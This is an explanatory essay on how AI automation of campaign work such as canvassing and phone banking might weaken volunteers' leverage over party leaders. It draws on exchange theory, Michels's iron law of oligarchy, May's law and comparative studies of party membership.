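# What happens to political accountability when campaigns no longer need volunteers

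## What campaign volunteers do, and how needing them might check a leader

Political parties and candidates have long relied on volunteers to win elections. A volunteer is anyone who does unpaid campaign work, whether or not they belong to a party. Their most familiar task is canvassing, which means contacting voters one at a time in person, usually at the door. Many scholars hold that leaders who needed volunteers had to listen to them. Artificial intelligence can now do some of this work, so leaders may have less reason to listen.

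### A shift at the door, and the other jobs

American canvassers typically start a shift by entering a code. Volunteers for James Talarico, a Texas Democrat who won a US Senate seat in November 2026, typed theirs into MiniVAN, a phone app that shows canvassers which voters to visit and what to ask them. The campaign's *MiniVAN Guide* (2025) explains the steps. The code brings up a map of houses and each voter's name, age and gender identity. The app also shows the voter's previous answers and any notes from earlier canvassers, such as to knock at the side door because the porch is under construction. The volunteer knocks, follows the script and enters the replies. The house then turns blue on the map, or orange if nobody came to the door. Syncing the phone sends the results to the campaign.

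Swing Left, a group that organises volunteers to help Democrats, describes a canvassing shift in its *Host guide* for the 2026 midterm elections. Each volunteer is assigned the 40 nearest doors that nobody has knocked on yet, and should expect to get through 35 to 55 in a shift because many voters will be out. The group tells volunteers to find the people who want to talk and to collect data. Volunteers also ask each voter to remind three friends to vote and to consider volunteering. Afterwards, the canvassers meet to discuss what worked.

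Canvassers first identify supporters and try to persuade undecided voters, then switch about two weeks before election day to getting known supporters to the polls, according to the *Canvass Training Guide* that Sister District, an American volunteer network, wrote for its members. Volunteers do similar work by telephone and text message, known as phone banking and text banking. A phone shift is about 80 calls, according to *Canvass How To & Training Materials* from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. Callers may find that 5 to 7 per cent of the numbers are wrong, which the materials describe as useful because it cleans the list before the busy final months.

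Much of the remaining work keeps the volunteer operation going. Volunteers recruit other volunteers, raise money and staff events. The Bernalillo Dems' *Canvass Training Outline and Roles for NM*, a planning document by Democrats in a New Mexico county, lists a possible "recommit captain", who signs canvassers up for next week or the whole season before they go home. Another volunteer would ask them for money at the end of the day, and another would plan the barbecue.

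Volunteers also tell the campaign what voters say. They record most of it as codes, and the NAACP trainers warn beginners against writing notes on the sheet instead. Volunteers can say more in a debrief. If supporters at many doors are angry about the same decision, the campaign can learn of it early, provided its volunteers feel free to report bad news.

### Volunteers, members, activists, paid canvassers and donors

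A party member has formally joined a party, usually paying dues and gaining some rights over its leaders, candidates or policy. An activist is a member or volunteer who gives regular time and cares about policy. A party can have far more members than activists. Burnell (2026) pointed out in *Activists are not as weird as we worry they are* that fewer than 3 per cent of people in the UK join any party, and turnout in the Labour Party's 2025 contest for deputy leader was just under 17 per cent, though voting takes much less effort than door-knocking.

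A party's selectorate is the group of people entitled to choose its leader or candidates. In the UK Labour Party, dues-paying members vote for the leader, while American primaries are open to a party's supporters more widely, as Bagg and Bhatia explain in *Intra-Party Democracy* (2022). Who belongs to the selectorate matters when measuring volunteers' influence, because a member who can vote on the leadership has power over the leader even without delivering a leaflet, whereas a volunteer with no vote has only their work to bargain with.

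Paid canvassers do the same job as volunteers, but for wages. They can also quit over a policy, but they lose income if they do, and a campaign with money can replace them. Donors, who supply that money, are a check on leaders too because they can stop giving, but wealthier donors have more influence. One person may be a member, a donor and a volunteer canvasser at once.

### Accountability to whom?

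Accountability is the ability of others to make a leader explain decisions, change course or lose office. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, uses a stricter definition, in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments and courts fit this definition well, but volunteers mostly do not, because no rule obliges a candidate to justify a Senate vote to them.

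Volunteers may have a bottom-up check on leaders, a limit that arises when people lower down can withhold something the leaders need. A leader who feels that limit may offer a concession, giving up policy, office or influence to keep volunteers working.

Whether leaders should face this kind of pressure is a separate question. The *Report on Democracy, Limitation of Mandates and Incompatibility of Political Functions* says that politicians in a democracy answer first to the citizens who elect them, but that this link is often weak. It describes elections as a distant and limited instrument, and says that politicians elected from party lists tend to answer to their party's leadership first. Activists can partly make up for this, but they are few and not a random sample of the electorate, so a leader who gives way to them may move away from what other voters want.

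Bagg and Bhatia discuss critics of party democracy such as the political scientists Frances Rosenbluth and Ian Shapiro, who hold that voters do best when strong, centralised parties compete for them. On this view, competition pushes leaders towards the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion. Giving power to the most enthusiastic participants pulls the party away from that voter and leaves ordinary voters with a muddled choice. Bagg and Bhatia grant much of this, but they object that competition fails when every party with a chance of winning shares a consensus that protects the very rich, because voters then have nobody to switch to. Organised members can resist that consensus from inside a party.

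They add, though, that members who vote one by one in internal ballots may simply follow the most famous leader, so members need to be able to act together. A trade union tied to the party might make that possible as well as the party's own branches do. This matters less where dissenters can easily found a new party. Their argument is about rights and organisation inside parties, not quite the same thing as the leverage of unpaid labour, but it carries over. Where activists mainly pull a party away from its voters, losing their leverage could leave voters better off, but the loss is more serious where volunteers were the only organised people in the party who were not rich.

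### Leaving, arguing and refusing

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for how people respond to an organisation that disappoints them, with "exit" meaning quitting and "voice" meaning pressing for change from within. Campaign volunteers can also take a course between the two by staying in the organisation and declining a particular task.

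Green (2026) reported in *Labour can't afford to ignore its membership crisis* that Labour lost almost 70,000 members in 2025, a fifth of the total. Green blamed disputes over welfare, winter fuel payments and farmers' inheritance tax, among other things, and described members as the people who knock on doors and deliver leaflets. By August 2026, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as party leader and prime minister. It is unclear how much the departures contributed to this, because Labour was also doing badly in polls and elections, and Starmer had faced revolts over policy.

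Supporters put pressure on Barack Obama by arguing with him during his 2008 presidential campaign. On 25 June he said that he would support a surveillance bill that gave telecommunications companies legal immunity, and the same day supporters formed a protest group on his campaign website. It grew to more than 22,000 members, the largest group on the site, and some of them threatened to ask for their donations back, according to *Online group turns sour on Obama*, in the Vindy Archives. Obama posted a long reply, and his policy staff answered questions for about 90 minutes, but he did not change his position, according to *Obama hears the FISA criticisms, and responds*, on Steve Benen's blog. The Senate then passed the bill with the immunity included. Most of the group were still pleased that he had engaged with them, according to an account on the liberal website Daily Kos. The protest made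 Obama explain himself, which is part of accountability, but it won no concession on policy.

Some parties' rules give volunteers a formal way to challenge their leader. In 2019 Conservative activists in Britain wanted Theresa May, then prime minister, to resign over Brexit. The party's rules let 65 local chairmen force an extraordinary meeting of the National Conservative Convention, the 800-member body that represents party volunteers. They did so for the first time in the party's 185-year history, PoliticsHome reported in *Tory activists tell Theresa May she will face unprecedented bid*.

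The same quarrel led some Conservatives to refuse to help with elections. The UK was due to leave the European Union on 29 March 2019, but the date slipped and the country had to hold European Parliament elections in May. Merrick (2019) reported in *Brexit* that the Conservative group on Derbyshire county council declined to help with them, arguing that the vote should not be happening. In a quieter refusal, one local chair kept working for the party but said she did not talk about its leader, Theresa May, at all in the council elections earlier that month.

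Other explanations fit the European boycott too. HuffPost UK's *Tory Local Parties Actively Decided Not To Campaign In European Elections* quotes an anonymous party source who said the Norwich association had passed a formal motion not to help, but it also describes activists who were tired after the local elections and expected to lose anyway. A party source pointed out that European elections were usually quiet. Protest, fatigue and pessimism all keep volunteers away, so a leader may not know which is the cause.

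These moves have little force when only one person makes them. If a canvasser stays at home, the app gives their 40 or so doors to the next volunteer who types in the code. To check a leader, volunteers have to act in numbers, or the leader has to fear that they will. The effect of that fear is hard to document, because a leader who drops an unpopular plan before anyone resigns leaves no boycott for newspapers to report.

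### The argument in four claims

AI labour substitution means using AI systems to do work that people would otherwise have to agree to do. Volunteers had leverage because campaigns needed their agreement, and software removes that need. After hearing an AI telephone caller, Sifry (2024), in *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work*, worried that campaigns might make less effort to find volunteers, and that a rich candidate with no real base could buy large numbers of such callers. He also noted that an AI caller can be trusted to stay on message, barring malfunctions. Human campaigners sometimes go off message, as the local chair did in refusing to mention Theresa May.

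Behind this worry stand four claims. The conclusion needs all of them, though each may be true only in part.

1. **Leaders depended on volunteers.** Field experiments bear on this, because they measure what a volunteer's work is worth in votes. The turnout effect is the change in whether people vote that campaign contact causes, and the persuasion effect is the change in whom or what they support. If both are tiny, leaders had less to lose than they may have believed, although a mistaken belief can constrain a leader just as well.

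2. **The dependence constrained them.** Formal models of the bargain show when it should. Comparisons across parties test whether those with many active members have less leadership domination, the degree to which a party's leaders, and not its activists, decide its policy. Case histories of parties that stopped needing volunteers come closer to the question, since they show what leaders did next. In all of this evidence the influence of unpaid work is hard to separate from the influence of a vote in the selectorate.

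3. **AI can replace the work.** Experiments can compare an AI system with a human canvasser or caller, and the record of recent campaigns shows which jobs have actually changed hands. The answer may differ from job to job. A former field organiser, writing under a pseudonym in The Walrus' *AI and Politics Can Coexist*, expected AI to take over calls, texts and office tasks, and thought that campaigns might put the savings into longer conversations at the door. *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms*, in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, adds coordinating volunteers to the list of things AI will do.

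4. **No other check takes over.** Here the evidence is mostly historical and institutional, and much of the case rests on argument. Concentration of power is a state in which few people can make major decisions without needing the consent or help of others, and volunteers are only some of the people whose help a leader needs. In the spring of 2019 Theresa May also faced Conservative MPs who wanted to change the rules so that they could remove her sooner. AI callers would not have rid her of them.

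## Theory: why leaders who need unpaid help give something in return

Campaigns do not pay volunteers, so leaders who want their work have to offer something else. Some political scientists explain parties by this exchange, and their theory is the main reason to think that depending on volunteers constrained leaders. Other theorists disagree, some arguing that leaders dominate their organisations however many members they have, and others that a leader who gives way to activists serves voters badly.

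### The exchange, step by step

*A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties* (Strom 1990) treats party leaders as entrepreneurs who mainly want the rewards of office. To win office, they have to find out what voters want and get supporters to the polls. They can spend money on this or recruit people to do it, and each can partly replace the other. A sensible leader keeps adding advertisements and recruits until one more of either would bring in no more than the leader gives up for it.

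Pollsters and advertising agencies expect money, but activists will often work for policy or for a share of the posts that a winning party controls, which is why Strom called them cheap labour. Leaders prefer recruits who care strongly about policy, because a policy promise requires no immediate payment. Strom drew here on the political scientist John Aldrich, who in 1983 modelled the decision to become an activist on the decision to vote. *The Influence of Special Interests and Party Activists on Electoral Competition* (Martineau 2012) summarises the finding of Aldrich and later modellers that parties move apart on policy when they care about keeping activists motivated.

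People who take on harder jobs usually also want something for themselves, such as a paid post or a candidacy. The Italian political scientist Angelo Panebianco called them careerists, as distinct from believers, who stay for the cause and the company of other members. He held that leaders have more freedom when followers cannot get the same rewards elsewhere. A careerist can take her skills to another employer, but a believer whose cause has only one plausible party has no other party to join, though she can still decline to canvass.

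The exchange is fragile because volunteers work before the election and the leader rewards them afterwards, if the party wins. By then the leader has the votes and a reason to break the promise. Volunteers who expect this will do less. An advertising agency avoids the problem by asking for payment up front or a binding contract. Leaders who will need volunteers again have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to keep the promise. That reason is weaker when nobody can tell how hard the volunteers worked, because a leader can then break the promise and blame them. Canvassing apps that log every door should make that excuse harder to use.

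Strom argued that leaders solve the problem by giving up some control in advance. They can let a party conference decide policy, or fill party posts only from existing activists. As a last resort, they can let members remove them. On his account, parties grant members internal rights, including votes in the selectorate, partly to get unpaid work, so the two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart.

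If volunteers became unnecessary, leaders would have no reason to make new commitments of this kind. Strom thought public subsidies were already having a similar effect. Later writers took up this idea in their thesis of the "cartel party", which depends on the state. Free television time and grants to party headquarters make capital-heavy campaigns cheaper, so leaders use more capital and less labour. But Scandinavian grants to local associations, which rise with votes or membership, may encourage parties to rely on people.

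Strom noted that concessions to the rank and file are difficult to reverse, and that leaders of new parties are usually freer than leaders of established ones. An old party might therefore keep its conference votes and leadership ballots long after it stopped needing door-knockers, and the effect of AI would appear first in new parties and in candidates' personal campaigns.

What would a freed leader do with the freedom? Strom described a party's behaviour as a weighted mixture of three pursuits:

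B = w₁V + w₂O + w₃P, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Party leaders can seek votes (V), the private benefits of office (O) and policy (P). Relying on volunteers makes them give more weight to policy. Without volunteers, that weight falls and the combined weight on votes and office rises by the same amount. In a close two-party contest, most of the increase should go to votes. Where many parties bargain over coalitions and results hardly depend on what they promise, more of it should go to office. Cheap campaign software could therefore make some leaders focus more on winning votes and others on the private benefits of office.

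*A Theory of Political Parties*, by Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, traces activists' power to an earlier stage, the nomination. It describes American parties as coalitions of interest groups and activists that agree on an agenda and screen candidates. A group that can block a nomination has power over politicians even if its members never canvass. AI would weaken that power only to the extent that it depends on the work these groups do in primaries.

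### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a party leader needs 10,000 more votes (the numbers here are invented). Volunteers can win them, but will work only if she adopts a policy she dislikes. She could instead win them through paid callers and advertising at £40 a vote, or £400,000 in total.

To compare the two, ask what she would pay to avoid adopting the policy. If the answer is £250,000, she should give in, because that is less than £400,000. If it is £500,000, she should refuse and buy the votes. The largest concession worth making is therefore the one that costs her exactly as much as the substitute:

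largest concession = votes the volunteers bring × price of a bought vote

(This assumes that she values the votes at £400,000 or more. If she does not, the lower figure is the limit.)

Now suppose software lowers the price of a bought vote, and the volunteers would settle for a seat on the policy committee, which she would pay £60,000 to avoid giving them.

| Price of a bought vote | Cost of replacing the volunteers | Policy change (costs her £250,000) | Committee seat (costs her £60,000) |
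|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £400,000 | Worth granting | Worth granting |
| £10 | £100,000 | Not worth granting | Worth granting |
| £1 | £10,000 | Not worth granting | Not worth granting |

A leader's volunteers lose their leverage as soon as she could replace them with software at a lower price, even if she never does and they go on canvassing every weekend. The number of volunteers campaigns still use is therefore weak evidence of whether they can still hold leaders to account.

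The limit is the most that volunteers could get. What they get also depends on the least they would accept. People who would canvass for nothing to keep the other side out have no bargaining power even when replacing them costs £40 a vote, so they lose none when a substitute becomes cheaper.

Software may also do only part of the job. Suppose it can win 6,000 of the votes at £1 each, but the other 4,000 still cost £40 each because those voters respond only to a person. Replacing the volunteers then costs £6,000 plus £160,000, or £166,000. The leader would refuse the policy change but still grant the committee seat. Most of the volunteers' remaining leverage comes from work that software cannot do.

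At £40 a vote, the leader has to raise £400,000, and the donors may want a policy of their own in return. At £1 a vote, she needs neither volunteers nor a large donor, unless her rivals spend so much that she has to keep up.

### When donors and volunteers compete

Martineau built a formal model of a party that draws on both. Policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1, with voters spread evenly along it. Some voters know where the two parties stand and vote for the nearer one. The others divide according to which party campaigns more. The parties choose their positions first. Then a single interest group decides how much money to give, and informed voters decide how much time to volunteer. The amount of work that each volunteer does is

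effort = κ × (value to her of her own party's policy − value to her of the other party's)

where κ (kappa) is her sense of how much her work matters, divided by what her time costs her. If the parties offer the same policy, nobody volunteers. Parties that need volunteers therefore have to stay apart. Nobody has to organise a boycott, either, since each person does a little less as the difference shrinks, and the leaders allow for this when they choose their policy.

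This theory depends on an assumption about why people volunteer. One volunteer's afternoon hardly ever decides an election, so a purely self-interested person would leave the work to others. Martineau assumed that activists reason as though everyone in their position would act as they do. If volunteers in fact turn out mainly for the company or because they dislike the opponent, their effort depends much less on policy, and leaders gain less by adjusting policy to suit them.

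He then compared two kinds of party. In the "mass party", money beyond a certain amount is useless without volunteers to match it. In the "electoral-professional party", a term from Panebianco, money and volunteer work can fully replace each other. If the interest group comes to want a different policy, both professional parties shift towards it, whatever the other conditions. But a mass party that depends on volunteers much more than its rival does can stay put or even move the other way, because it could not use the extra donations.

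The change from mass to professional party does not always give the interest group more influence, since mass parties that find volunteers easily may already be competing for its money. Its influence is certain to rise only when volunteers also lose motivation (a fall in κ), after the change or because of it. It is easy to imagine AI causing this, if people who learn that software can make their calls conclude that their own calls no longer matter. But Martineau set κ from outside the model, so the link from technology to discouragement is a plausible guess rather than a result he derived.

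Whether this hurts voters depends on what the donor wants. If the donor prefers a policy more extreme than any the parties would offer under pressure from activists alone, it gains at the voters' expense. If it prefers the exact middle, and volunteers care little enough, both parties converge there.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how far it applies to AI. It assumes that everyone votes, so volunteers can only persuade, whereas much of their real work is getting known supporters to the polls. It also assumes that a pound always buys the same amount of campaigning. Cheap software would let each pound buy more, but leaders could also manage with less money, so it is unclear whether donors would gain or lose influence.

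Researchers also disagree about how far money can replace activists. Martineau cites Paul Whiteley and Patrick Seyd, who surveyed British party members and argued in 2002 that parties could not entirely buy the skills of local activists. If they were right, volunteers kept some leverage through the television age, and the question is whether AI systems have the skills that parties could not buy.

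### Michels: leaders are harder to replace than members

In any exchange, whoever is harder to replace gets the better terms. The exchange theorists stress how much leaders need followers, but Michels argued in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, that followers need their leaders more. He knew Germany's Social Democratic Party from the inside, and its claim to run itself democratically made it a hard test of his thesis.

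Michels argued that ten thousand members cannot regularly meet and debate, so they send delegates. At first the members keep these delegates under tight control. An Italian farm workers' league, for example, would not let its representative negotiate wages without written authority signed by every member, and some early English unions picked delegates by lot. Then the work grows more complicated. The organisation needs people who know the law and can speak in public, so it trains them, as the German socialists did at a party school in Berlin from 1906. Members have jobs and cannot follow the details. After some years nobody else can do what the officials do, and they stay in office. Michels's conclusion, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

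He also showed that leaders threatened to stop work, the tactic that the exchange account attributes to volunteers. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with their own members about a general strike. All but three won their seats back. Members kept these parties going with their subscriptions but still had little say over policy.

If volunteers became unnecessary, Michels would expect little change in who decides, because he thought members never decided much. The loss would be in the one limit on leaders that he recognized, their fear of rivals. He wrote that united leaders nearly always beat the members, and that the danger to them comes from new leaders who take up the members' discontent. Established leaders therefore keep in touch with members' opinions and give ground when they must, to stop a rival from forming. Michels dismissed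 this as feigned submission, but the motive hardly matters for accountability if the leader still changes course. With AI, an incumbent could do without the discontented members, but a challenger would also need fewer of them to mount a campaign.

In *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, Drochon finds most of the later criticisms of Michels in a letter that his mentor, the sociologist Max Weber, sent him in December 1910. Weber argued, among other things, that members are not always more radical than their leaders. Michels assumed in his book that workers wanted revolution, so he treated every moderate decision as a betrayal. If most members wanted better living conditions, as later research suggests, the moderate leaders may have been listening to them. Whether a leader's moderation is a sign of domination therefore depends on what the members wanted. Drochon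 adds that Michels did his own organising around Marburg, a small university town where many members were craftsmen or printers who tended to defer to educated men.

### When activists choose to follow

Dewan and Myatt (2006), in *Leading the Party*, turned part of this argument into a game. Each activist backs one of two policies, A or B. A policy succeeds only if a large enough share of activists supports it, and if neither gets there, the party splits and fails. All of the activists want the better policy to win, but they do not know which one it is. Each has only a private impression of the party's mood, picked up from meetings and conversations at the conference. The question is when they would do better to follow a leader. The answer depends on one number, which the authors named Michels' Ratio:

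R = (π_A + π_B) × √ψ ÷ λ

Here π_A and π_B rise with the share of activists that each policy needs, ψ (psi) measures how accurate each activist's impression is, and λ (lambda) measures how much the choice of the right policy depends on the mood. When R is above 1, any activist would rather dictate the policy than leave it to the conference, and the others will follow if she makes a speech that everyone hears. When R is below 1, one speech is not enough, but a group of k activists who pool their impressions and speak with one voice can still lead the party if k × R is above 1.

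Suppose, as an invented example, that each policy needs 70 per cent support, so π_A and π_B are each about 0.52. With ψ = 1 and λ = 2, R is also about 0.52, and it takes two leaders to bring everyone into line. If the right choice depends more heavily on the mood, with λ = 5, R falls to about 0.21 and it takes five leaders. An oligarchy can therefore be very small, and in this game the members accept it because it serves them.

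That is partly because Dewan and Myatt set aside the possibility that leaders and members want different things, which was the part of the iron law that most worried its author. Their game explains why people might hand over power, but not what happens if the leaders misuse it.

Activists matter in this game because a divided party fails. If a leader could win with software regardless of what activists did, she would have nothing to coordinate and no need to persuade a conference. But she would lose the conference's information, and policy follows the party's mood more closely when many people act on their own impressions than when one person acts on hers. A leader who cared about getting policy right might therefore keep consulting volunteers, but she could stop when she disliked their answers.

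### May's law: whose views do volunteers bring?

Some critics of the check that volunteers place on leaders accept that it works. In 1973 the political scientist John May proposed the "special law of curvilinear disparity". He divided a party into its top leaders, a middle layer of local officers and activists, and its ordinary voters, and argued that the middle layer holds the most extreme views. Top politicians need to win elections, which keeps them near the average voter. Most voters do not care enough about politics to hold extreme opinions. Activists give up their evenings because they have strong convictions, and their careers do not depend on the result. The law is called "curvilinear" because extremism rises and then falls from the top layer to the bottom.

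If May was right, leaders reward their volunteers with policies that voters do not want, and automating the volunteers' work should free leaders to move towards the public. Strom described Labour's 1983 platform as electorally suicidal, and thought that the conflict between winning votes and letting members decide policy was especially sharp for the party after 1981.

In the invented example, suppose the volunteers' policy drives away 3,000 voters, so that their work gains 7,000 votes on balance. Leaving aside the lost votes, the most the leader should give up for their help falls from £400,000 to £280,000 when a vote costs £40, and is £7,000 when a vote costs £1. If the policy drove away 12,000 voters, she should refuse it however much a vote costs, because she would lose more votes than she gained. A leader who is free to refuse will never knowingly accept such a bargain. The serious damage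 comes when she has already handed the decision to others, such as a party conference. AI removes the need for the volunteers' work but leaves the conference in place, so it may do less to bring old parties back to their voters than May's law would suggest.

Surveys of party members and politicians have given the law mixed support. Dewan and Myatt also showed that activists can favour ambitious policies, which need very wide support, without having extreme preferences. An activist's support matters only when a policy is just short of the support it needs. If an ambitious policy is that close, many other people must have formed a good impression of it, which is a reason to think it is good. The activist therefore leans towards the more ambitious policy, though she wants the same things as everyone else in the party.

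May's argument also assumes that leaders put winning first. Strom pointed out that leaders usually rise from among the activists, so they tend to care more about policy than the average voter does. Where a party promotes only from within, its next leader has probably spent years canvassing and may share the volunteers' views without any bargain. A party that no longer needed volunteers would in time have fewer such people to promote, and more of its leaders would come from outside.

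## Comparative data: do members and activists hold party leaders back?

Party membership in Europe's established democracies fell by almost half on average after 1980, and by at least a quarter in every country, according to a 2013 LSE article. If leaders had to please their members, as the exchange theory holds, this loss should have changed how parties behave. Political scientists comparing dozens of parties across countries and decades have found some evidence that strong activists restrain leaders, but very little that a large membership does.

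### How many members are left

The newest counts come from Britain. Labour's donations fell along with its membership in 2025, according to LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026). Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, overtook Labour while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, with 268,631 members, LBC reported. Labour probably had well over 500,000 when Starmer became leader in 2020. British membership as a whole remains below its 1950s peak, but people still join in waves, first Labour under Jeremy Corbyn and more recently the Greens and Reform UK, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Who are Britain's party members and what do they think?*

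Party membership has fallen just as unevenly elsewhere. Van Haute, in *Party membership in Europe*, traces most of the decline to social democratic, conservative and Christian democratic parties, which used to be very large. Between 1990 and 2010 the British Conservatives lost 84 per cent of their members and the Danish Conservatives 66 per cent. The Greens grew, but they started too small to offset the losses. Of 47 parties in six countries, about 23 per cent kept their membership steady or increased it between 1960 and 2010, according to LSE's *Not all European parties are losing members*. In Central and Eastern Europe, party members typically make up only 1 to 3 per cent of the population, according to Hefele and Muzergues's *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe* (2026).

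These figures are rough. Parties supply them and have reasons to exaggerate, as van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke warned in *Going, going, . . . gone?* (2011). Some of the decline may only reflect better record-keeping, as parties remove people who stopped paying years ago. Many studies also start in 1945, when membership was unusually high. Mass-membership parties were rare before the Second World War.

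Parties that lose members hire more staff, spend more money and depend more on state subsidies, according to van Haute. This exchange of labour for capital, which Strom described, began long before campaigns had AI, but it is still incomplete. Members still do more campaigning than registered supporters or online followers, especially the demanding jobs, and they recruit many of the supporters who help them.

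### Whose opinion do parties follow?

Testing whether activists restrain leaders requires a measure of who controls each party. In 1989 the political scientists Michael Laver and Ben Hunt asked experts in many countries to score, on a scale up to 20, how much influence each party's leaders and activists had over its policy. In *Why Political Parties Change Their Positions*, Schumacher, de Vries and Vis (2013) subtracted the activists' score from the leaders' score and shifted the results so that the lowest was zero. Activists control parties near 0 on this scale, and leaders control those near 28, the highest score. The average party scored 18.6.

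They then followed 55 parties in 10 European democracies from 1977 to 2003. They took the parties' positions from the Comparative Manifesto Project, whose coders sort the statements in each election manifesto into 56 categories. A party's place on the left–right scale is the share of its manifesto on right-wing themes minus the share on left-wing ones. They took voters' positions from Eurobarometer surveys, which ask people to place themselves between 0 (left) and 10 (right). This let them compare two possible influences on a party, voters in general and the party's own voters.

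Leader-dominated parties followed the average voter. The French-speaking Christian democrats in Belgium, who scored 24, moved about 6.4 points on the manifesto scale for each point the average voter moved. Activist-dominated parties did not follow the average voter, and if anything moved the other way. They followed their own voters, and more strongly the more control activists had. Labour, which scored 15, was in between. It moved about 7 points for each point its own voters moved, but showed no reliable response to the average voter.

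After a term out of government, parties with very strong leaders changed their positions more, while parties with strong activists changed theirs less. Losing seats had no such effect, although the researchers had expected leaders to react to that too.

These results fit the exchange theory, but they rest on a few parties. The link with the average voter is significant only among the eight or nine parties at each end of the scale, and most of the sample lies in between. The effects are also small. The average voter never moved more than 0.43 of a point between elections, and a move of that size would shift the Belgian party by less than 3 points. Parties moved 11 points on average from one election to the next, so most of their movement had other causes.

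In this account, activists make party leaders more responsive to people who already vote for the party and less responsive to the country as a whole. Critics of party democracy would expect this and regret it. However, a leader who changes policy because she is out of office may be trying to become acceptable to a coalition partner rather than following anyone's opinion.

### How well the result holds up

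If activists tie leaders to a programme, leaders without that tie should change the programme more often. Schumacher and Giger's *Do leadership-dominated parties change more?* (2018) reports a clear positive effect of leadership domination on platform change in two datasets. Because domination had been rising, they expected party programmes to become more fluid. A later study, *Do more inclusive parties change less?* (2023), pointed out that they had counted the issues on which a party changed, not how far it moved. It also noted that the effect was significant only for changes of position, not for changes in how much attention parties gave to an issue.

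The 2023 study covers 47 parties in 10 Western European countries between 1995 and 2019 and uses a broader measure of democracy inside parties. A party scores higher if members vote on candidates, leaders or policy, if its rules recognise factions, if party bodies help to write policy, and if local and regional levels share in decisions. The author built this score twice, once from party rulebooks and once from an expert survey. On both versions, more democratic parties moved less on the overall left–right scale. When the author separated economic from cultural issues, the estimates were still in the same direction, but most were no longer statistically significant.

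Contrary to expectations, the more democratic a party was, the more it seemed to change position on the issues it talked about most. The author suggests that leaders may find such a change less risky once members have endorsed it. If so, members can be useful to a leader who wants to change course, because their consent makes the change look legitimate.

In *What Makes Parties Adapt to Voter Preferences?*, Bischof and Wagner (2017) also examined which parties follow the average voter, using the same 1989 expert scores for parties in eight countries. Parties with strong activists appeared to follow the average voter less, but the estimate was smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. The parties that clearly ignored the average voter were those that concentrated on issues their rivals neglected. Bischof and Wagner had 148 observations, against 324 in the 2013 study, and did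 not look separately at each party's own voters, which may partly explain why their results differ from that study's. They also noted that activists sometimes want to win as badly as leaders do and accept compromises to do so.

The expert scores may partly reflect the behaviour that researchers use them to explain, since an expert who has watched a party follow the opinion polls may conclude that its leaders are in charge. Schumacher and colleagues also applied a single set of scores from 1989 across a quarter of a century, arguing that party organisation changes slowly. Only 4 of their 55 parties had centralised or decentralised candidate selection in that time. If organisation is that stable, the study compares different kinds of party and provides little evidence about what happens to a party when its activists lose power.

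### Larger parties, stronger leaders

Schumacher and Giger (2017), in *Who Leads the Party?*, found that parties with more members tend to have stronger leaders, contrary to the simplest version of the volunteer argument. They combined the 1989 scores with a similar expert survey from 2008, covering 72 parties in 11 countries, and placed each party between −1 (activists decide) and 1 (leaders decide). Parties with many members scored about 0.34 higher than parties with few, after allowing for age, ideology and several other differences. This gap is slightly larger than the typical spread between parties.

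They offered an explanation similar to Michels's. In a large party each member has less influence, so a larger share stay inactive, while the leaders control a bigger bureaucracy. Estimates of the share of members who are active range from 10 to 45 per cent, and participation tends to fall as parties grow. For example, a hypothetical party of 100,000 members with 10 per cent active would have 10,000 activists, while one of 30,000 with 45 per cent active would have 13,500.

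Another possible explanation follows from the exchange theory. A leader with more canvassers than she needs has less reason to keep the discontented ones happy. A large membership would then weaken each volunteer's position by making them easier to replace, and AI callers would do the same on a larger scale. Schumacher and Giger did not test this. Their data include the number of members but not how many canvassers a party needed at election time.

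In older data on 24 parties in five countries between 1955 and 1989, membership size made no significant difference to leadership domination. Poor measurement may explain the missing pattern, because these surveys relied on a single expert per country, while the later ones averaged the answers of at least ten. It may also be that size did not help leaders in the decades when parties depended most on their members, but the data are too thin to show this.

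Average leadership domination rose between the 1990s and the 2000s while membership was falling, but this does not show that one caused the other. The pattern was not universal, as about 32 per cent of the parties became less dominated by their leaders.

### Who chooses the leader

Many parties have tried to make up for a shrinking membership by giving members a vote on the leadership. Schumacher and Giger tested whether this restrains leaders, using 37 parties that they could compare in both 1990 and 2007. Parties that had widened the group choosing their leader over that period moved further towards leadership domination than those that had not, by about 0.15 on the same scale. The political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair had predicted this in their work on the cartel party. Conference delegates can organise against a leader, but ordinary members at home mostly hear from the leader's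 own office.

Schumacher and Giger were cautious about cause and effect, because a leader who already dominates a party may widen the selectorate to confirm her position. In their data, though, wider selectorates did not go with weaker leaders.

Poguntke, Scarrow and Webb (2025), in *Party leadership selection and party leaders' powers*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion from a different kind of evidence. They read party rulebooks from 31 countries, mostly dating from 2017 and 2018, and counted how many of five rights each one gave the leader: to attend the party executive, attend the congress, summon party officials, summon the congress and represent the party to the outside world. Parties whose members or supporters choose the leader gave that leader significantly fewer of these rights than parties in which a congress or committee chooses, and were more likely to let members vote on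 other matters, such as parliamentary candidates. This seemed to them to reflect a general commitment to giving members power rather than a trick to get round the activists. The size of the membership made no significant difference.

Their earlier work on 26 European countries had suggested the same. Scarrow, Webb and Poguntke (2022), in *Intra-party decision-making in contemporary Europe*, found little sign that membership ballots produced less competitive leadership contests than other methods. Poguntke and colleagues also cite research on Austria, where leaders chosen by a wider selectorate tended not to last as long. This matters for accountability because losing office is the heaviest penalty a leader can face.

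The two sides disagree largely because they measure different things. Schumacher and Giger used experts' opinions about who decides policy. Poguntke and colleagues counted leaders' formal rights, some of them minor. A leader can attend the party congress even if the rules do not mention her right to do so, and she might write the manifesto without holding any of the five rights. But the rules are written down, so counting them does not depend on an expert's impression.

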